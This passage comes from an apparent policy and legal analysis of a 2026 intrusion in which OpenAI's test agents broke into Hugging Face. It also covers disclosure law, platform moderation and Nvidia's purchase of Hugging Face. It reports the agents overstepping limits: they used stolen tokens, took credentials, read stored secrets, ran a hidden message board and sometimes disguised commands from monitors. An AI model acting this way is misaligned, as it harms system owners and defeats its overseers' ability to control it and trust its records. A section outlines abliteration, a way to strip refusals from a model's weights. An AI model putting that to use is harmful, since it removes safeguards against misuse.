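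Hugging Face is not a defendant, and a win for California would not decide whether Hugging Face's security was adequate. Other states are also pursuing OpenAI. Alabama announced a subpoena over the intrusion in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida had already sued over alleged harm from ChatGPT, and the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida's case could help establish whether American courts treat AI software as a product, which would also matter to companies that build on free models.

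### A stolen customer database under both systems

Suppose that in January 2027 a company in Dublin starts selling an app that transcribes meetings. It has 10,000 customers in Ireland and 10,000 in California. An engineer built the app around a free transcription model that an unknown account had uploaded to Hugging Face. The model's page showed no security problems, but code hidden in its repository copies customers' email addresses, passwords and recordings to a stranger's server.

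The Irish customers' best claim is against the company under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which lets people seek compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a company has to prove its security was appropriate, even when outsiders took the data, so the company could not rely solely on the argument that it was the victim of a crime. Testimony from an engineer who ran unknown code beside customers' passwords without testing it would weaken the company's defence. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

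Product liability would add little for these customers, because the model copied their data but did not destroy it. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on checking components would not apply yet, because the app went on sale eleven months before the rule takes effect.

The Californian customers would probably plead negligence and breach of an implied promise to keep their data safe. A California resident recently brought a similar suit against OpenAI and its supplier Mixpanel after hackers took users' details, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). California's privacy act also allows people to claim roughly $100 to $800 each when certain businesses lose passwords or other sensitive data through poor security. If the Dublin company is large enough to be covered, 10,000 customers could claim a total of about $1 million to $8 million without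 proving their individual losses.

Both groups would have more trouble suing Hugging Face. In Europe, the company would rely on its immunity as a host. Suppose a researcher had reported the model in March 2027 and Hugging Face had ignored the notice until May. It would lose its immunity for that period, but the delay would not have harmed these customers, because the app already contained its own copy of the model. The European case would therefore depend on whether Hugging Face knew about the malicious code before the engineer downloaded the model. In California, Hugging Face would rely on Section 230 and also argue that it had no relationship with the app's customers.

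A claim based on the clean scan result would avoid some of these defences, but the customers never saw the result. The Dublin company's engineer did, so the company is better placed to bring this claim. Hugging Face would rely on its terms, including the $50 liability cap for free services, which the company could overcome only by proving gross negligence or worse. No court appears to have decided whether a model platform is liable for a mistaken scan result.

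Everyone has a strong claim against the uploader. The Dublin company and the Californian customers could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the Irish customers could sue under Irish law. A court could order Hugging Face to hand over the account's records, but the records may contain only a disposable email address and the location of a rented server.

The result would be different if the account belonged to the Welsh university group and someone had stolen and used its access token. The group did not intend any harm, and the open-source exception would protect it from strict liability. The customers could argue that the group was negligent with its token, but they would have to persuade a court that people who give away a model owe a duty to the customers of every company that uses it. A court might well refuse, because such a duty could expose a few volunteers to claims from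 thousands of strangers.

The Dublin company would therefore probably pay most of the compensation in both systems. If it went bankrupt without insurance, its customers might have no one left to sue except the uploader.

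## What is disclosed after an intrusion, to whom and when

The Dublin company's customers could sue only after learning that someone had taken their recordings. They would rely on the company to tell them, and the company might rely on Hugging Face or an outside researcher to find out that the model was malicious.

"Disclosure" covers four acts. Someone who finds a flaw can report it privately to the software's maker, who can repair it before criminals learn about it. A company that suffers an intrusion can notify the people whose data or passwords are at risk. It can also report the intrusion to authorities, such as the police or a privacy regulator, and it can publish an account of it.

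Making one of these disclosures does not achieve the purpose of the others. OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July 2026. That let JFrog start on a repair, but it did not help Hugging Face, which the agents entered five days later.

Publishing too early can also defeat the purpose of a private report. OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, described the software its agents had broken through but did not name it, and OpenAI identified it as Artifactory a week later (OpenAI, 2026). If JFrog was still working on a fix, the delay was sensible, because many other companies run Artifactory and attackers would have known where to look.

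### Legal deadlines

The main reporting laws set very different deadlines, and most of the reports go to authorities, not to the public.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Whom it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data | Privacy regulator, and affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high | A platform, laboratory or downloader that holds personal data |
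| NIS2 Directive | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team | A platform, if it counts as a cloud service |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Makers of software, such as JFrog |
| US securities rules | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | Investors, through a public filing | Companies with publicly traded shares |
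| California's frontier AI law | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities | Developers of the most powerful models |

The GDPR applies only if the intruder reached personal data. At Hugging Face the agents read metadata about searches, which might identify someone. If the company learned of this on 13 July, when it cut the agents off, its 72 hours to notify a regulator ended on 16 July, the day it published its first notice. Hugging Face published that notice as a blog post, which does not count as a report to a regulator, and mentioned telling law enforcement agencies but no privacy regulator. It may have told one without saying so, or decided that the data posed no risk to anyone.

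Under NIS2, the European Commission's rules for cloud companies treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident. The agents took four private repositories of source code, which would probably count as one. If NIS2 covers Hugging Face, a first warning was due by about 14 July.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September, so they did not apply to the July intrusion. A manufacturer must now report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents were not malicious, because nobody wanted them to break in. That would be a poor reason not to report the flaw, since it endangers other customers equally whoever finds it first.

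The American securities rules did not apply to Hugging Face or OpenAI in July, because neither had publicly traded shares. Nvidia is publicly traded, but its buying Hugging Face might not lead to more disclosure, because Nvidia would have to file a report only if an incident mattered to its own investors. An intrusion that was serious for Hugging Face might be minor for a company so much larger.

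California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering what OpenAI's agents did. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", all but one kind of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so this exception might not apply. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could argue that stealing test files fell far short of that. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, a report was due by 3 August.

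None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that its agents had broken in. The European laws mostly place the duty on whoever holds the data, runs the service or makes the software. Under California's law, the report goes to the state. A rule that developers must tell the owner of any system their agents enter, within a day of finding out, would fill this gap with little burden on developers. OpenAI voluntarily told Hugging Face within a day of linking the intrusion to its agents.

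### From the break-in to the full accounts

The two companies took 46 days to get from the break-in to the fullest public accounts of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the agents entered Hugging Face |
|---|---|---:|
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its first notice | 5 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
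| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement | 10 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | 16 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their review | 46 |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion three days after cutting off the agents, and OpenAI did so two days after its alert. Both disclosures were quick, given that neither company had finished investigating. OpenAI took longer to discover that its own agents were responsible.

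OpenAI had an early chance to find out when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading its notice, but it asked only, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

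Hugging Face therefore had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. If the companies had shared their findings on 17 July, OpenAI might have shut the agents down before 19 July, when they took over one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. That depends on when Hugging Face found the server name and whether anyone there could tell whose it was. Still, the incident is a good argument for sharing server names, account names, file hashes and other technical traces early. Hugging Face could send them privately to the large AI laboratories to avoid showing an attacker what it had found.

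### What each account added or corrected

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first seemed to describe different attacks. Hugging Face said on 16 July that the intruder had used a malicious dataset. OpenAI said on 21 July that the attack had used stolen credentials and unknown flaws. The Record called the two routes "materially different" and noted that OpenAI had not said what data its agents accessed or for how long.

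Later reports showed that each company had described part of the same attack, which used both stolen tokens and malicious datasets. In July, someone running a similar service who read OpenAI's statement might have hurried to replace passwords, while someone who read Hugging Face's notice would have checked how their machines open uploaded files.

Hugging Face also corrected its description of the intrusion. It first said in a notice that both weaknesses in its dataset workers let the intruder run code. According to the 27 July timeline, which Schneier quotes, the first weakness only let the intruder read files on the worker. A company that responded to the notice by blocking unauthorised programs would have left that weakness open.

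The July timeline was much more detailed than the notice, and Hugging Face revised it within days. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected the duration by distinguishing the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face. It also clarified that ExploitGym's makers had no part in OpenAI's test, and softened its claim that the agents had taken answer keys.

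Another correction concerned Modal, an outside company. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face "quietly updated" the timeline on 29 July to say that Modal's own systems were not compromised. Readers of the earlier version could have blamed Modal for a weakness in its customer's service. Dubach considers such revisions a sign of honest reporting as long as they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew and when. A note at the top of the page would also reach people who had already read the old version.

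OpenAI's first statement was partly accurate but flattering to the company. In it, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team received an alert on 19 July, but it confirmed the connection with Hugging Face's help. The statement also omitted the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, after which OpenAI had resumed its tests.

On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services directly. Forlini noted the next day that OpenAI still had not said when it realised that its models were responsible.

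The August report contained the most damaging facts, including OpenAI's concession about the early signals. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know that the agents' message board existed. Yet one OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and the agents' internet access in late May, and on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June. This information had not reached the people who decided whether the tests could resume.

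The report also revealed that on 26 May agents had used Hugging Face users' leaked tokens to create a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, which happened 46 days later. A prompt warning would still have let Hugging Face cancel those tokens and watch for similar activity, though it probably would not have led anyone to the flaws in the dataset workers.

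### The 2024 notice about Spaces

Hugging Face disclosed an earlier intrusion about as quickly as the 2026 one, but in much less detail. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) came out on Friday 31 May, in the same week that the company detected unauthorised access to secrets stored in Spaces. Hugging Face said it suspected that an outsider had accessed "a subset" of the secrets, but did not say how many, when the access took place or how the intruder got in. TechTarget covered the disclosure under the headline *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*.

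| | May 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Not explained | Malicious dataset, two weaknesses |
| Direct contact | Emails to users whose tokens the company had revoked | A promise to contact affected parties as required |
| Advice to users | Replace any key or token, and consider tokens with narrower permissions | Replace access tokens and review recent account activity |
| Authorities | Police and data protection authorities | Police |

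The 2024 notice came with better immediate protection. Hugging Face had already revoked some of its own tokens, so a thief couldn't use them even if their owners never read the email. It couldn't revoke every secret, because an application on Spaces might also hold a database password or a key for another company's service. Only the uploader could replace those, so the advice to replace everything was important, but many uploaders may never have seen the blog.

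The 2026 notice was more useful to other companies because it explained how the attack worked, but it was less precise about users. Hugging Face acknowledged on 16 July that it did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data, which was better than giving a reassurance it might have had to withdraw.

The 2024 notice also said Hugging Face had improved its ability to find leaked tokens and cancel them automatically, a claim outsiders could check later. Two years later, an OpenAI agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. The company may have caught thousands of others, so this doesn't prove that the improvement was worthless, but a regulator or customer could ask why these 14 still worked.

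### Warning people who already have the file

When Hugging Face disables a malicious repository, nobody else can download it, but the copies already on people's computers remain. Hugging Face does not appear to routinely notify people who have downloaded malicious models.

Warnings often come from whoever found the malicious file. After reporting the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, halaali198 published advice for anyone who had loaded it, telling them to treat the computer as compromised and replace every password accessible from it. News sites spread some warnings, as heise online did in *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. But people who download models have no particular reason to read security blogs, so they may miss these warnings.

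The platform knows more about past downloaders than anyone else. Hugging Face counts model downloads on its own servers when someone requests certain files (Hugging Face, *Models Download Stats*). For datasets, it counts all the files that one internet address requests within five minutes as a single download (Hugging Face, *Datasets Download Stats*). It offers its largest customers anonymised logs of individual requests for their models (Hugging Face, *Publisher Analytics*). It also gives organisations a page showing how much data each member has downloaded (Hugging Face, *Download Analytics*), so it can link at least some downloads to named accounts.

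These records would not provide an accurate list of victims. Forty reporters who fetch a dataset through the same office connection within five minutes would count as one download, while a program that fetches it every night would count about 30 times a month. A request that only checks whether a dataset file exists can also count as a download. The fake Privacy Filter's 244,000 downloads were mostly artificial, so a mass mailing would have reached few real people.

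Hugging Face could still warn people without a complete list, because it has an email address for everyone who was signed in when they downloaded the file. The five malicious GGUF repositories had 2,428 recorded downloads when Düzgün reported them. If a quarter of these came from signed-in accounts, the company would have had to send at most about 600 emails. The logs might also show which version each person received. This would have mattered with Mir2k's models, because people who downloaded one before the chat template changed needed different advice from those who downloaded it afterwards.

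Hugging Face can't email people who downloaded the file without signing in. It could show them a warning through its download software, or list removed files on a public page that companies' security tools could check automatically. It can't directly warn people who got the model from a cloud company's catalogue or a copy on Ollama. It would have to warn the other service, which would then have to warn its users.

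To send recalls, a platform must record who downloaded what, and some people, such as a journalist studying extremist models, have good reasons to keep that private. Deleting the records after six months would limit the loss of privacy while still covering most cases, since most of the malicious repositories found in 2026 were taken down within weeks. Criminals would also imitate recall emails to trick people into installing something more harmful. The platform should therefore ask people to sign in and read the notice on its site, and should never include a program to download in a recall.

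European law already has a similar rule for online marketplaces. Under Article 32 of the Digital Services Act, a marketplace that learns it has carried an illegal product must inform consumers who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. If it can't reach them all, it must publish the information. The rule covers purchases, so it doesn't apply to free models. When Hugging Face removes a malicious file, the act generally requires it to explain the decision to the uploader, but not to warn the people who downloaded it. Extending Article 32 to confirmed malware would require that warning.

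The platform should have the main duty to warn, because it holds the records and can contact many people at once. An uploader whose stolen token led to the intrusion should help by explaining which versions are safe. Companies that download models can make themselves reachable by using an account whose email somebody reads.

Without a recall, other disclosures may never happen. Suppose a malicious model copies recordings from the newspaper's computers. Under the GDPR, the newspaper has 72 hours to report the breach after becoming aware of it. If nobody tells the newspaper that the model was malicious, those 72 hours may never begin, and the confidential source will not know to take precautions.

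### Whether disclosure makes companies accountable

The argument for disclosure is that outsiders can judge the facts once they are public, and that consequences follow. The July intrusion offers some support for each step. The public learned that OpenAI had resumed its tests after two alerts. Security experts criticised the decision, and some asked why prosecutors had not brought charges. California sued 82 days after OpenAI published its technical report.

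It is harder to show that disclosure caused the lawsuit, because the attorney general's office also demanded information directly. That demand revealed about three times as many losses of control during testing as OpenAI had published.

That difference supports the most obvious objection, that companies write their own accounts and choose what to include. OpenAI titled its first statement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. A reader who saw only that title might not guess that one company's agents had broken into the other's systems.

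One reply is that several parties held evidence about the same events, so none could easily invent a version that suited it. Hugging Face recovered the agents' commands from an outside server, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. The two companies weren't fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and gave Hugging Face special access to OpenAI's models. But the agents also left files in public repositories, where outsiders could study them. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 of these files. Such evidence is valuable because neither company could decide what to release.

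### What an invited investigator can find out

For the review by METR and Redwood Research, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

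OpenAI gave the researchers more access because they asked for it. Their first visit was supposed to be the only one, but after they wrote in draft reports that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. A journalist could not have obtained any of this from the company's blog.

The review's conclusions also differed from the companies' first explanations, including on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. It found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, an agent had made one command look like another. These changes were small, but they show why an investigator should compare an agent's own record with independent logs.

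However, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The researchers could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, so they did not study how the behaviour began in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs. They could therefore explain much about what the agents did, but not why staff let the test continue after the first alert, which matters more for judging OpenAI.

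OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The researchers stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. That assurance is useful because their reputation would suffer if it were false.

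Greenblatt and the other two researchers also wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in editing. They stood by their conclusions, but even honest investigators cannot be completely independent if they need companies to invite them again.

One commenter on Greenblatt's report called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American air crash investigators get. The National Transportation Safety Board does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, but the board decides what to examine and publishes its own conclusions.

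METR has since called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which models were involved and which safeguards were active, then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repairs would work. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one. This approach would suit serious incidents, but too few people are qualified to investigate every minor escape so thoroughly.

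### Lawyers, lawsuits and protected reporting

Lawyers can limit what a company says even when its engineers want to be open. OpenAI reported that it hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because conversations with lawyers, and some work done for them, can stay secret in court. This protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the firm to prepare it. A cautious lawyer may decide that having no written report is safer, which leaves engineers with less to learn from.

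Candid disclosure can also invite lawsuits. A customer whose dataset leaked could cite Hugging Face's admissions about the missed alert and the shared credential in a negligence claim. The customer would have much less evidence to cite if the company had written only that it "takes security seriously". If companies end up paying more because they were candid, others will disclose less.

But secrecy carries legal risks too. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and a company that hides an incident may face a worse claim of the same kind if the incident comes out. Hugging Face's customers also had reason to value its disclosure, because they could see which weaknesses it had found and ask whether it had fixed them. These incentives work best for large incidents that are likely to become public anyway, and do little for a near miss that only a few employees know about.

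Aviation deals with this by protecting safety reports while still holding people responsible for their conduct. In the United States, people suing over a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The programme removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. Crimes and deliberate violations are not protected.

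A similar programme for AI laboratories and platforms could have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff found agents using Artifactory to reach other systems. OpenAI could have reported the near miss confidentially, and the programme could have warned other companies that agents were misusing package servers. Hugging Face's customers could still have sued over the later intrusion, with logs and witnesses as evidence. NIS2 already has a modest version of this protection, since reporting an incident under it does not by itself increase a company's liability.

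If managers decide not to report, protection for companies doesn't help, and employees need protection of their own. California's frontier AI law prohibits developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the danger must generally be specific, substantial and connected to a catastrophic risk, unless the employee is reporting a breach of the act itself. An engineer who saw agents using the internet in late May might not have qualified, because the agents then seemed to be looking for missing files. The EU's whistleblower directive would protect more people, because it covers breaches of rules on network security and data protection without requiring a catastrophic risk. But an employee who reports a worrying near miss that broke no rule could fall outside both laws.

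## Who sets a platform's rules and who checks that it follows them

Many of a platform's most important decisions would be legal either way. Hugging Face, for example, chooses which lawful models to host and how to handle complaints about them. It also writes the rules that guide those choices, and its own staff decide whether someone has broken them.

### How Hugging Face got a content policy

According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face launched its sharing service without public terms or a content policy. Its first terms, in May 2021, contained little about moderation beyond a right to remove anything that caused concern. A content policy followed in August 2022, two months after the dispute over Kilcher's extremist chatbot, but it had clear rules only for comments and discussions. For models and datasets, the company asked the public for suggestions. In June 2023 it put all content under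 a single list of prohibitions, which included malware. It also promised to consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

Hugging Face can still act against content that its policy does not list. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that allows this because of "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning". The company can therefore respond to a new kind of attack without first rewriting the policy, but uploaders cannot know in advance what the clause covers.

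Regulators have changed the rules too. In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had amended its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material. Uploaders must now take steps to minimise the risk that their models will produce such material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does not act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. There appears to be no similar penalty for failing to enforce its rule against malware.

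### Reports, gating, removal and appeal

Suppose the newspaper finds password-stealing code in a model. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other") and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. The list of reasons doesn't include malicious code. The public discussion may warn other visitors before staff act, but the attacker may also see it and start preparing a new account. Reports about comments go to the moderation team, and it would be easy to add a similar private route that sends malware reports to the staff on call. The public notice could follow once staff had disabled the file.

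Platforms can also make a model harder to get without removing it. On Hugging Face, an uploader can gate a model, so that downloaders have to accept conditions and share their contact details first. Nobody at Hugging Face checks those details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that gating may be closer to "friction theatre" than to real prevention. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers in 2023, but people soon shared it on BitTorrent. Gating still helps security by giving the uploader a list of people to warn if the model turns out to be dangerous.

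Uploaders who disagree with Hugging Face's decision to remove their content or close their account can write to its legal team, according to ConductAtlas. ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right* quotes the company's promise to take part "in good faith" in proceedings before a certified outside body if that fails. That body's decision does not bind the company.

Platforms with clear rules have not always removed content that breaks them. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as central to the policy, which prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Yet 404 Media reported in July 2025 that the site hosted about 5,000 models made to imitate real people. Users had copied them from Civitai, a site for image-generating models, which had banned such models that May and deleted at least 50,000. Five months later,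 Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Their file names were explicit, so a keyword search would have found them, and Gorwa and Veale had recommended searching model descriptions this way in 2023.

### Models with their refusals removed

The companies that publish open models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as writing ransomware. Anyone who has the weights can undo this training with a technique called abliteration, which builds on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. An engineer gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages its internal activity for each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, r, in the model's internal space that tracks refusal. The engineer then edits the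 weights so the model can no longer produce activity along r. (If r has length 1, each relevant weight matrix W becomes W − rrᵀW.) The model keeps most of its other abilities.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", about 0.2 per cent of its catalogue. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a capable open model, from an uploader called Audnai. The version's name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai, without "for-offensive-cyber" in its name, stayed up with gated access. A version from the account dealignai also stayed up, although its page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its makers claimed to have tested it producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not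 answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one of the three.

The policy's wording does not explain the difference. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". An abliterated model is designed to answer anything, not specifically to help with break-ins, but dealignai's version seems to break the rule by its makers' own description. The policy also prohibits content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". If that covered every model able to write malware, Hugging Face would have to remove many of its best programming models, so the rule makes sense only if it depends on the uploader's purpose.

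Critics think hosting these models gives criminals too much help. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said that highly capable models are now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". His company sells protection against cyberattacks, but tests by Anthropic support his concern. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate test, after researchers had removed its safeguards, it complied with every harmful request. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering everybody models with the safeguards already removed.

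Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the abliteration tool Heretic, replies that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". Refusals also hinder defenders. In July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the models refused.

GitHub had a similar dispute in 2021, after it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and partly because researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub first drafted a new rule that covered malware supporting ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, GitHub narrowed the rule to cases where attackers use GitHub's servers to deliver malware. It still hosts Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks that professional testers use every day and criminals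 can also use.

A platform has a security duty to remove a model that steals its downloader's passwords, whatever the downloader meant to do with it. An abliterated model, which has been altered to stop it refusing requests, can help a criminal or a tester checking their own employer's network, so the decision to host it is mostly a judgement about how people will use it. The platform's duty is stronger if it also runs the model on its own machines, because it then supplies the computing power and can notice abuse.

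That judgement should still be consistent. If Audnai's two versions were about equally capable, uploaders mainly learned from the October removal to choose milder names. Hugging Face could instead consider both what an uploader advertises and what the model can do. It could test only versions of the most powerful open models, since a weak model called "uncensored" is of little use to a criminal.

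Gorwa and Veale propose "evidence packs", standard forms that set out what a complaint must show about a model's potential for harm. These would suit such cases, because a complainant could attach test results and Hugging Face could cite them when explaining its decision.

### What Nvidia's ownership would change

*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face's shareholders would get about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go towards keeping its staff.

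Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, keep supporting other companies' clouds and chips, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's computing. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, lists four and reports that three appear in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The promise not to require Nvidia's computing appears only in Huang's post. Huang also wrote that Nvidia "can help improve" safety, but gave no budget or way to measure success.

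Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face was only nearing profitability, but Nvidia could certainly afford to improve the platform's review of scanner alarms. Under Nvidia's ownership, a lack of money would hardly excuse leaving alarms unreviewed. Reviewing every alarm from the least accurate scanner in the earlier GGUF example would take 142 specialists. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $28 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the purchase price.

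Nvidia has more to gain from fighting malware on Hugging Face than from strict rules against misuse. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates that seven companies provide about 70 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Cheap open models would give more businesses a reason to buy its chips, so Nvidia gains if people trust the site. Malware drives those businesses away, but misuse mostly hurts people who never buy chips, and strict rules against it would shrink the catalogue.

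Developers also worry about neutrality, which Hugging Face's executives had described in January as a source of its strength, according to Gizmodo. The worry extends to security. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site, more than any other contributor. If a scanner flagged one of these and a similar model built for a rival's chips, and staff paused downloads of only the rival's, even an honest mistake would look like favouritism. Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra told Axios that Nvidia would also see early which models and datasets were becoming popular. Security staff may need download logs to investigate attacks, but Nvidia's sales and product teams do not.

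Clément Delangue told CNBC he intends to run an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Asked about competition law, he argued that the deal would spread power more widely because companies with closed models now hold so much of it (Fierce Network, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*). His argument may be true of models, but it does not cover Nvidia's power over rival chipmakers.

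The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after competition authorities objected (The Next Web, 2026). This time, regulators could approve the purchase on condition that Hugging Face treats all uploaders equally, and appoint someone to monitor it. That condition would be much easier to enforce than a promise in a blog post. But competition authorities would be checking for favouritism, so a platform that neglected everyone's security equally could still comply.

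A publicly listed owner also attracts attention from investors and journalists. However, the accounts of a far larger company might not show Hugging Face's security spending separately.

### What package registries do

Programmers have dealt with similar problems for years on package registries, which distribute software for use in other programs. The two largest are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Both let people publish open packages for free.

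Donors and sponsors pay for much of PyPI's security. The non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, and in 2025 it turned down a $1.5 million US government grant because the terms would have restricted its diversity work. Part of the grant would have paid for automatic checks on every new package. Anthropic later agreed to give the foundation the same amount over two years, with an emphasis on security. The sum is small for a service on which much of the AI industry depends, and the episode shows how easily such funding can fall through. Microsoft owns npm through GitHub and so ultimately pays for its security, much as Nvidia would for Hugging Face's. That funding is steadier, but it leaves one company to decide how much security is enough.

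Since August 2024, PyPI's administrators have been able to quarantine a suspicious project. Nobody can install a quarantined project and its owner cannot change it, but staff can still examine the evidence. By the end of that year, the administrators had quarantined about 140 projects based on reports from people, and had restored only one. Hugging Face could copy this procedure unchanged for reports from people, but not for raw scanner alarms.

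When npm removes a malicious package, it often puts an empty placeholder under the same name so that a stranger cannot claim it. Placeholders on Hugging Face would prevent the takeover of abandoned names that Unit 42 demonstrated.

PyPI has required all users to log in with two-step verification since the start of 2024. It also offers "trusted publishing", in which an automated build service proves its identity and gets an access token that expires within minutes. In September 2025, a self-spreading program used stolen credentials to compromise more than 500 npm packages, and GitHub responded by restricting long-lived tokens. Short-lived tokens would suit companies that publish models automatically, but would help less with individuals who upload models by hand.

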